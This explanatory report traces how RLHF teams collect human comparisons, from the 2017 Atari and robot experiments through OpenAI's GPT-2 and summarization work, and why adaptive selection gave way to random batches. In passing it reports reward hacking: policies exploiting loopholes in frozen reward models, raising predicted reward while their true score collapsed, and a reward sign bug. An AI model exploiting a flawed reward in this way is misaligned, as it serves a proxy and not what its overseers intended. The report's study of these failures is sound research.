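# Why industrial RLHF collects human comparisons in random batches

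## How comparisons train a reward model, and what it means to choose them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it late in a language model's training, when the model already writes fluent text but may still ignore an instruction or give an unsafe answer. People compare responses and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters which responses people see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks and used an algorithm to pick the comparisons sent to people. Companies that later used RLHF on language models generally skipped that step and had people label large batches of prompts and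 responses that no algorithm had picked for their value in training the model.

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, shows the standard procedure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as labelers, the people who supply the judgments. The work then ran in three steps:

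1. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, a prompt being the text a user sends to the model. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result was the first policy, the usual name for the model in training that produces the responses.
2. The policy produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked them. A judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another is a comparison, or label. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score predicting human preference.
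3. The policy answered about 31,000 prompts with no labeler involved. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

A team can repeat the last two steps, labeling responses from the improved policy and training a new reward model on those labels. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from policies trained only by imitation.

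The reward model stands in for the labelers, and its mistakes carry over into the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes how a policy trained against a flawed reward model can get high scores by exploiting the flaws. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. It also matters which responses people label, because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on responses unlike any that people have judged.

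### From a judgment to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. No labeler ever supplies the correct number. The training data hold only winners and losers, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects them to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

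P(a labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

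Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it lowers the loss

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so it is 0.27 for the expected pick, A, and 0.73 for the surprising pick, B. At a gap of 3 points, the gradient for the expected pick is only 0.05.

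A surprising answer to an easy question may also be a mistake. Labelers sometimes choose the worse response even when the better one is obvious, but the plain formula gives such errors almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

### Which comparisons are worth a label

Adaptive selection, which the wider machine-learning literature calls active learning, means choosing comparisons by what the current model would learn most from. Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, distinguishes a system that picks from a large pool of unlabeled items from one that sees items one at a time and decides on the spot whether to pay for a label. With a pool, the procedure for RLHF is a loop:

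1. Draw many candidate pairs of responses.
2. Score each pair by how much its label would be expected to improve the reward model.
3. Send the best pair, or the best few, to a labeler.
4. Retrain the reward model with the new label.
5. Score the remaining candidates again with the retrained model, and continue until the budget runs out.

The choice of comparisons depends on the score in step 2. A natural starting point is Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down a model's parameters. For a reward model whose output is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues give the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins, multiplied by a term for how much the two responses differ in those features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 at 73% and 0.05 at 95%, so a label on the 95% pair carries about a fifth as much information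 as a label on the 50% pair, other things being equal. A label on a predictable pair adds little information because it will almost always match the model's prediction.

The feature-difference term also matters. If two responses are identical, each is equally likely to be preferred, but a label on them provides no information because their features don't differ.

Sending every toss-up to the labelers would be a mistake, though, because a reward model can predict 50% for two different reasons. If labelers compare two competent wedding toasts, one funny and one tender, they split according to taste, and the model may be right to predict an even split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the human judgments, and a better estimate of the reward will not remove it. The model may also predict 50% for two mathematical proofs, one of which contains an error that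 any mathematician would catch, if it has seen few proofs in training. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more labels can reduce it.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built a selection rule on this distinction and called it BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It relies on entropy, a measure of unpredictability that, for a question with two answers, runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit at 50%. The rule considers every version of the model that fits the labels so far, and computes

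expected information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

In practice, a developer can approximate "every version" with an ensemble of reward models trained from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. The table shows the formula applied to three invented pairs.

| Pair | Predictions in the ensemble that A wins | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Expected information |
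|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious winner | All 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Matter of taste (the toasts) | All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar subject (the proofs) | Half 90%, half 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Only the proofs get labeled. A rule based only on the average prediction would rank the toasts just as highly, and Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which such rules repeatedly chose from the noisiest part of the data. Their own experiments used Gaussian processes, a type of model for which the uncertainty calculation is tractable. With large neural networks, the result depends on the quality of the ensemble, whose members may agree and still be wrong.

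Recent RLHF papers seem to disagree about whether near-ties are worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that pairs with a small difference in reward are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) discards many such pairs as intrinsically ambiguous. It drops any pair for which the average entropy of the separate predictions exceeds a threshold, which corresponds to a predicted preference between about 29% and 71%.

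A near-tie is worth labeling while it is still unclear whether the two responses are about equal. A formula in the slides accompanying Stanford's course book *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* supports this. For a common design criterion, the gain from labeling a pair is log(1 + p(1 − p) × v), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other and v is the remaining variance in the model's estimate of their score gap. For a toss-up (p = 0.5) whose gap is still very uncertain, say v = 4, the gain is 0.69. Once earlier labels have established that the two responses are about equal and v has fallen to 0.01, the gain is only 0.0025.

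Early in training, all members of an ensemble may give two responses similar scores only because none has been trained on anything like them. The filter in *AERO* would then discard the pair, even if a labeler could quickly tell which response is better.

Human disagreement is not always noise in the ordinary sense. *JUCAL* (2026), which deals with classification in general, recommends collecting more labels when epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each case when aleatoric uncertainty does. In RLHF, an obvious thing to measure is who gave the label. Liu and colleagues stress that labelers differ in expertise and values, so a split that seems random from the text alone may follow a regular pattern once the model also has information about the labeler. The survey covers methods that choose the labeler along with the comparison.

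### Timing, policy and selection are separate choices

A team choosing comparisons for RLHF has to decide when to gather labels, which policy supplies the responses, and whether a model picks the individual items. Accounts of RLHF often treat words such as "online" or "batched" as a full description of this choice, but neither word specifies all three decisions.

Collection is online if labels arrive continuously during training, offline if they all arrive before it, and batched if large rounds of labeling alternate with training. Data are on-policy if they compare responses from the current policy or a close predecessor. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defined four procedures that vary these choices. Its experiments used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human labelers. The table compares the four procedures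 with *AERO*, which also replaced people with a reward model in its main training runs.

| Procedure | When labels arrive | Source of responses | What picks the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline (Asghari and colleagues) | All before policy training | Starting policy | Chance |
| Periodic (Asghari and colleagues) | In rounds of 25,600 | Policy from the previous round | Chance |
| Online (Asghari and colleagues) | 64 at a time, during training | Current policy | Chance: two of sixteen responses |
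| Information-directed (Asghari and colleagues) | 64 at a time, during training | Current policy | A model of reward uncertainty |
| AERO (Singhal and colleagues) | Round by round, during training | Current policy | An ensemble, which also picks the prompts |

The online procedure updates both networks after every 64 comparisons and always uses fresh responses, but it randomly chooses which two of the sixteen to send to labelers. Comparing it with the offline procedure therefore measures the value of fresh data and frequent updates. Measuring the value of adaptive selection requires comparing it with the information-directed procedure, although the reward models in those two procedures also differ in design. Singhal and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call online DPO a passive baseline. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate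 reward model, and its online form draws both responses from the current policy without trying to find an informative pair.

On-policy data do not require online collection either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of responses from the current model before training starts or resumes, which avoids having to consult a judge throughout the run. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, says that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" loosely to mean responses from the current family of models.

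Comparisons can be collected in batches without being chosen at random. The original BALD rule picked one item and retrained the model before picking the next. *BatchBALD* (2019) identifies this as a bottleneck for deep networks, which take a long time to retrain, and notes that users of BALD usually label a group of the highest-scoring items together. But ten near-copies of one informative pair would all score highly, even though labeling the first would make most of the others redundant. *BatchBALD* therefore scores the group as a whole. The Stanford slides recommend a similar method for RLHF with a fixed pool of responses. It chooses a whole batch for labelers to work on in parallel, using a criterion that gives redundant comparisons less value. A company that sends out thousands of comparisons at once could use such a method, but the uncertainty estimates might not be good enough to make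 it worthwhile.

The usual industrial practice, random batch collection, means labeling many prompts and sampled responses at once, with no model choosing the individual items. Singhal and colleagues similarly describe the traditional pipeline as uniform random sampling of prompts from a given corpus. "Random" is slightly misleading, because people make many choices when they assemble the corpus. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface, and added prompts that labelers wrote. They left out data from customers who used the models in their own products. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, allowed at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. The resulting prompts for the reward model were weighted heavily towards open-ended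 writing, with 45.6% requesting generated text and only 2.6% posing a question to answer from a supplied passage. These decisions all shape what the reward model can learn, but none is based on what it already predicts well.

It is hard to tell how closely current practice follows this pattern, because companies publish little about it. Lambert considers preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, and the mix of human and AI judgments behind the leading models is unknown. The evidence for random batches therefore comes mostly from older papers, such as the one on InstructGPT, and from practitioners' accounts. Neither would contain much evidence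 if a company had quietly gone back to adaptive selection.

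## Adaptive queries in 2017 and the first comparison of costs

Christiano and colleagues worked with video rather than text. They trained policies to play seven Atari games and to control eight robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, while hiding the score or programmed reward from the learning system. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of the policy in action and marked the one in which better things happened. In this setting, the team could choose the pairs at little expense, but doing so did not reliably help.

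### How the system picked its clips

Three processes ran side by side. In one, the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards. Another selected pairs of clips and sent them to a person, and the third trained the reward model on the answers. The team used an ensemble of three reward predictors, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons so far. The average of their outputs served as the policy's reward, and the differences between them guided the selection:

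1. Draw about ten times as many candidate pairs as people will see. The conference version of the paper specifies that Christiano and colleagues took them from the policy's latest behavior.
2. Have each of the three predictors estimate which clip a person would prefer.
3. Compute the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. Send the pairs with the highest variance to the labelers.

Suppose the predictors estimate the left clip's chance of winning at 90%, 90% and 10%. The variance is 0.14, so the pair ranks high. Like BALD, the rule skips pairs that all the predictors rate near 50%.

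Three predictors give a rough measure of disagreement. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) retested the rule in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, counting each predictor's choice as one vote. With three votes, the variance is 0 if the predictors agree and 2/9 if they split two to one, so it can separate contested pairs from uncontested ones but cannot rank the contested ones. Christiano and colleagues described their own rule as a crude approximation. They would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, an idea they credited partly to Akrour and colleagues (2012), but they left that to future work.

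The rule resembled one that Daniel and colleagues had published in 2014, and the idea of comparing short segments of behavior came from Wilson and colleagues (2012). Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories, meaning complete records of a policy's behavior. By using short segments instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

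Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. A label could therefore reach the reward model before the policy had changed much. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. The reward models were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units for the robots and four small convolutional layers plus a layer of 64 units for Atari.

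Scoring the extra candidates took little compute. For 5,500 Atari labels, a tenfold pool holds 55,000 pairs of clips, or 2.75 million timesteps of play at 25 timesteps per clip. Each training run lasted 50 million timesteps, all of which needed a predicted reward, so scoring the pool added at most about 5.5% to the work of predicting rewards. Training three predictors instead of one added more compute than that.

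Live labeling also caused some problems. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and were told to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips. They also worked at uneven rates, which Christiano and colleagues suspected had concentrated some labels in narrow parts of a game. They attributed irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who had strayed from the schedule. A research team could tolerate these problems for a few hours of labeling.

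### Fresh clips helped more reliably than chosen ones

The team tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining, a procedure known as ablation. A program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. It supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The team averaged results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

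One version picked pairs at random but still collected them throughout training. Comparing it with the full method isolates the effect of selection, and Christiano and colleagues reported that selection made performance worse in some tasks, without naming those tasks in the text. Another version used a single reward predictor. It also had to use random pairs, because selection relied on disagreement between predictors, so its results cannot show whether selection helped.

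Another version, which gathered all its labels at the start of training, did badly. As the policy learned, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The paper concluded that people need to give feedback while the policy is learning.

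The evidence that fresh data helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing pairs helps. The version with random pairs also had fresh data, and it sometimes beat the full method. But the averages come from few runs, so modest differences between the two versions could be chance. The program also made no labeling mistakes, which probably favored selection, since tired contractors may make the most mistakes on contested pairs.

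The offline test was harsher than industrial practice because its clips came from the start of training, when the policy still acted almost at random. The first policy in a pipeline like InstructGPT's can already write competent answers, so a batch of its responses covers much more of what the final policy will produce. The Pong result shows that early labels can go out of date, but a language-model team can't infer from it how often to collect new ones.

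### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labor

The preprint of the 2017 paper contains a short cost estimate. Christiano and colleagues rented a machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month. Training on an Atari game took about a day and so cost roughly $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The conference version omits both the estimate and the conclusion.

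The argument holds for these numbers. A method that needed half as many labels would save $18 of the $61 total, but a 72% increase in the computing bill would cancel that saving. An hour of an engineer's time on the selection code would probably cost more than $18.

The labor figure is low, though, because five thousand labels in five hours means one every 3.6 seconds without breaks. At 750 labels an hour, the rate assumed in the follow-up study on Atari games, the same wage would raise the cost to about $48. Neither figure includes the cost of recruiting contractors, checking their work, or having each Atari contractor first play the game for five minutes.

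The cost of labeling depends more on the task than on the wage. If a labeler needed a minute to read and compare two pieces of text, 5,000 labels would take 83 hours and cost about $600 at minimum wage, and considerably more if the subject required expertise. Training a language model also costs far more than a day on one graphics card. Labeling and training costs therefore both rise, and the Atari figures don't show which rises faster.

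The estimate also treats labels only as a cost to reduce. In Breakout, the trained policy scored 20, or 50 with enough labels. When more data still improves results, better-chosen labels could produce a better policy for the same money. Christiano and colleagues' argument applied to any method of saving labels, including better reward models, and they did not offer the estimate as a reason to abandon adaptive selection.

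### The Atari follow-up returned to random clips

A team that included three of the 2017 authors dropped adaptive selection in its next study. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained policies on nine games using both human comparisons and recordings of expert play. They chose clips uniformly at random and used one reward model instead of an ensemble. They wrote that they would ideally have selected clips by uncertainty, but that the 2017 method "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed the reward model's updates.

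This is direct evidence of why a team gave up the method, although it is only one sentence, with no published measurements. The training schedule suggests why the slowdown mattered. The policy trained for 100,000 steps against a fixed reward model, and the reward model then trained on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs. An ensemble of three would have tripled the reward model's training time unless the team added hardware.

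The schedule also brought human labeling closer to batch collection. In most experiments a program supplied the labels immediately. Contractors instead labeled clips about every six hours, or once every 12 training rounds. With 500 rounds, that makes about 42 sessions over roughly ten days. The full schedule called for 500 labels before training and 6,300 during it, so an average session had about 150 comparisons, or 12 minutes of work at 750 comparisons an hour. The pairs were random and came in batches, but they were still on-policy.

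Another experiment by Ibarz and colleagues helps explain why random clips could be good enough. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback. The new policies exploited loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. With continuing feedback, labelers could mark down such behavior as soon as it became common, and the team found no persistent exploitation of this kind.

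A policy that exploits a loophole tends to do so repeatedly, which makes the behavior easy to catch with random sampling. If the behavior takes up a tenth of play, 19% of random pairs will include at least one clip of it, or about 28 of the 150 pairs in an average session. Random sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. A behavior in one clip out of a thousand would appear in about one pair every three sessions, so a good selection rule could be worth using to find such failures.

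Later studies of simulated robots and other control tasks found more benefit from adaptive selection. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on a four-legged robot and found that ensemble disagreement and a simpler rule, based on the entropy of a single model's predictions, both beat random sampling. Both rules led to more ties in the simulated labeler's answers than random sampling did, yet produced better policies. Rules that spread queries widely across the available clips did no better than random sampling and took longer to run.

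The benefit varied with the task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reported an improvement on some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and no difference on others. Shin and colleagues found that, on fixed collections of recorded behavior, ensemble disagreement did better than random queries on 14 of 16 datasets. Random queries did better on one of the running-robot datasets and on a traffic-merging task, where they scored 110 to ensemble disagreement's 89 on a scale where 100 matches training on the true reward.

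The 14 wins are weaker evidence than they appear, because four were by less than 1.5 points and each result was averaged over only three runs. On most of the datasets, a policy trained with a constant reward did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, so those datasets barely tested reward learning. Shin and colleagues identified five datasets where the reward clearly mattered, and disagreement won on four of them.

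The reward model also learned from very few labels. In the simplest maze, it had five initial comparisons and five chosen ones, so a single wasted label was a tenth of the data. Selection can help more at that scale than in a project with tens of thousands of labels. Its benefit also depended on how the team measured uncertainty. When Shin and colleagues replaced the ensemble with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, the chosen queries often did worse than random ones. A rule similar to the 2017 one later failed on language models.

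Researchers in simulated control still disagree about whether selecting which pairs to compare is worth the effort. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used ensemble disagreement in every experiment because it had reliably produced the best policies. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues trained policies to balance the preferences of several simulated teachers and drew their pairs at random. An entropy-based rule gave them only a modest gain, while random sampling covered a broad range of behavior and needed no extra components.

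## From continuous labeling to large batches, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI next moved the method from games to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarize Reddit posts. The labels came from Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages labelers and delivers their work under contract.

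Like Christiano and colleagues, the team collected labels throughout training, but it drew prompts at random and had the current policy respond to them, without trying to pick informative labels. The problems that led OpenAI to give up continuous collection therefore arose without any adaptive selection.

### How labeling and training ran together

To keep the reward model from going out of date, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending the policy's latest responses to labelers, who chose the best of four. Training ran for 2 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one response to one prompt. A formula set how many labels the system needed before episode n:

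l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the total for the whole run. If the labelers fell behind l(n), policy training paused until they caught up.

The formula puts most of the labeling early in training. Of the labels collected during training, the system needed 44% by the quarter mark and 75% by the halfway point. The last quarter required only 6%.

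The reward model was trained once before the first episode and then 19 more times, at evenly spaced label counts. In a run with 60,000 labels, the retrainings were at most about 3,000 labels apart. Because labels arrived fastest at the start, about half of the retrainings happened in the first 29% of policy training. Each retraining started from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

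To keep the labelers busy, the system sent out another batch of queries whenever the total sent fell below l(n) + 1,000, so at least 1,000 queries were waiting for an answer at any time. Five percent of queries went to five labelers each so that the team could measure agreement. The system sent a steady stream of extra queries, each mixing two responses from the original model with two from the current policy, to measure how often the policy had improved on the original. The labelers' answers to these queries also went into the training set.

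### Half an hour per answer

A label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the response, according to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). If 1,000 queries are always open and each stays open for half an hour, labelers must answer about 2,000 an hour, so 60,000 labels take 30 hours.

The true rate was probably higher, since 1,000 was a minimum. According to a summary of Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, the rate was roughly 5,000 labels an hour with a wait of under 30 minutes, which would mean up to 2,500 open at once. Part of the difference may come from repeated queries and test questions, which add to the labelers' work without adding new queries.

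The delay would have limited adaptive selection in this system. Any rule would have had to choose each query without the answers to the 1,000 or more already open. The reward model was also retrained only once every 3,000 labels, or every hour and a half at 2,000 labels an hour. Its estimates would have stayed the same in between, so a rule based on them would have kept selecting the same kind of item.

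Waiting for each answer before choosing the next item was impractical. At half an hour per answer, 60,000 labels would take 3.4 years, and even the 5,000 labels for a style task would take 104 days. The Atari contractors had answered in a few seconds. For selection purposes, OpenAI's continuous system already worked in batches, so with text and an outside workforce, a selection rule would have had to pick large groups of queries at once, as *BatchBALD* does.

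### One bug could stop everything

Ziegler and colleagues said they abandoned continuous collection because the software was too complex, the machine learning was hard to debug, and label quality was hard to control.

The software had to collect data, train the reward model and train the policy at the same time on a distributed system. This slowed development, and a bug in any of the three jobs broke the whole run. When the jobs run one after another, an engineer can save each job's output and rerun only the one that failed.

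Debugging the machine learning was also awkward because the labels, the reward model and the policy's own training were all changing together, and any of them could have made the policy worse. The team often had to switch to offline work to find the fault, for instance by training a reward model on its own. It then returned to the continuous system until the next problem.

A well-known bug from the project is a weaker argument for batches than it may seem. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the policy kept writing fluent English but was optimized for the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished.

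"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested giving labelers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that a Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line. In a batched system, nobody labels while the policy trains, so no labeler would have been there to stop the run, and the same bug could also have gone uncorrected until morning.

### How quality control failed

Scale AI normally had labelers check one another's work. OpenAI's deadline ruled that out, and Scale AI described keeping up quality without such checks as a new challenge for the company. It relied mainly on hidden test questions:

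1. A small group of trusted labelers learned the task from written instructions and examples that the researchers had labeled.
2. They labeled a large number of responses from the original GPT-2. Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed.
3. Scale mixed these items into the freelancers' ordinary work and tracked how each person did on them. How often a freelancer saw a test depended partly on how confident Scale was in that person's work.
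4. Freelancers who did badly lost access to the task.

The tests worked best at the start of a run, when the real items also came from the original GPT-2. As training changed the policy's writing, the tests became easier to distinguish from the real items. A freelancer could then have answered the tests carefully and rushed the rest, although Ziegler and colleagues don't report that anyone did. The tests also became a weaker check on honest labelers, because someone who judged the original GPT-2's output well might not judge the new policy's output well.

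The tests were also easier than ordinary work, because Scale kept only items on which the trusted labelers agreed. The tests could catch someone clicking at random, but were less suited to catching a labeler who used a shortcut that usually gave the expected answer.

Speed made every failure of the tests more harmful. It takes several wrong answers to identify a poor labeler, and by then the system might already have trained the reward model on that person's earlier labels. With a batch, a team can remove those labels before training starts. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a run ended, sometimes long after.

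The label counts also exclude the cost of screening workers. Scale paid for test answers and for work it later discarded. In a short run, screening could easily cost more than the labels used, though a vendor could spread that cost over several projects by keeping the good workers. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would therefore have saved less than half the money.

#### A habit of rewarding copied sentences

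The most serious failure concerned what labelers looked for in a summary. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It copied selectively, usually skipping openings such as "hello".

Copying had an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For the untrained model, the count was 6 out of 30 on each dataset. In its instructions, the team asked labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so labelers who favored copied text were partly following them.

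Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, although the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI concluded that labelers were saving time by choosing summaries that copied the text. The labelers even preferred the article's first three sentences to the policy's output.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed continuous collection for their failure to notice this habit. A batch would have given them time to read the labels before training on them, but they could still have missed the habit if they didn't use that time. The trusted labelers who supplied the test answers may have had the same habit, in which case other labelers who had it would have scored well on the tests under any collection schedule.

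After the project, the team measured agreement on 100 of the queries that five labelers had answered. Two researchers labeled the same queries. The table shows the chance that two people chose the same response out of four.

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
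| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the researchers did not. This evidence is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points. These figures also come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. In both sets of figures, the researchers agreed with the labelers much less often than with each other.

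### What the team stood to lose by going offline

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies offline, with all labels collected on the original model's responses. They then asked labelers to compare these policies' responses with those of policies trained online on the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels | How often labelers preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
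| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh responses made no clear difference to the style tasks. The team suggested this might be because those tasks need so little data. A pretrained language model can already recognize sentiment after a few examples. In summarization, the online policy performed better, and the offline policy's summaries often contained false statements.

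The size of the win on Reddit is uncertain because the paper's results table gives 64%, as above, but its introduction gives 71%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Each percentage rests on 1,024 prompts, so the choice of prompts would typically move it by only a point or two. But two policies trained on the same kind of data can perform quite differently, and the team could not afford to repeat runs that needed human labels. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance alone may shift a result by ten points, compared with the 14 or 15 points by which online collection came out ahead.

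Online training also did better on the news dataset, by about 3 points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this gap might be largely noise. Online training did better on both datasets, which makes a real benefit more likely, but the experiment can't give a reliable estimate of its size.

The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of working more slowly, which is better-checked labels. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it collected even the offline labels under the half-hour deadline. The offline policies therefore relied on old responses whose labels had been checked no more carefully. The people who judged the results also came from the same workforce that supplied the training labels, and apparently shared its taste for copied text.

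### Batches leave room for selection

Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as a middle course. The reward model would stay fixed while the policy trained, and each new batch would be drawn from the latest policy. Each batch could take much longer than 30 minutes, leaving time for quality checks. If something went wrong, engineers could work on the reward model alone. Retraining from scratch on all the labels would remain easy, because human labels are too expensive for the dataset to grow very large.

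The team had not tested this plan, but pointed to *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), in which Li, Miller and colleagues trained a question-answering bot at Facebook on feedback from a simulated teacher and from people. They found it easier to have the bot answer a batch of many questions between updates, because updating it after every answer would have meant synchronizing the copies of the model that were talking to different people. Their results changed little with batch size.

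That is useful evidence about logistics, but the learning problem was simpler. The bot picked short factual answers, and the feedback trained it directly, so there was no reward model whose flaws it could learn to exploit between batches. Batch size could matter more in summarization, where OpenAI's offline policy did worse.

Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that batches suit adaptive selection. The human labels train only the reward model, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem, so existing methods for choosing a batch of items to label can be used to select from the policy's responses. The methods they cited choose items on which the model's predictions have high entropy, items whose labels would change the model most, or items that a classifier can easily tell apart from those already labeled.

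The three reasons for leaving continuous collection explain why OpenAI moved to batches, but not why it would fill them at random. Selection should have become easier to build after the change, because a team that labels in rounds can score candidates while the policy and reward model stay fixed, using a separate program that cannot crash the training run.

Selecting which comparisons to label had come to require more compute. Christiano and colleagues could score ten times as many candidates as they needed with little compute. For 60,000 summarization queries with four responses each, a tenfold pool would have required 2.4 million responses, and the policy generated only 2 million in its entire training. Selection would therefore have more than doubled the number of responses to generate and score, even before adding an ensemble. A smaller pool would have required less compute, and Ziegler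 and colleagues did not mention the added compute as an obstacle.

### Summaries in large batches

OpenAI put the plan into practice the next year. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They sent large batches of comparisons to labelers and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. They called this offline collection, but it fits this report's definition of batched collection.

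At the same time, the team also began to manage its labelers closely. It recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendors Scale and Lionbridge, and built its own labeling website. New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries and got immediate feedback on some of them. Those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement stayed on. They could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video.

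The team paid labelers by the hour rather than per comparison, so they had less reason to look for shortcuts. The task also made them slow down. Before seeing the original post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then chose between two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

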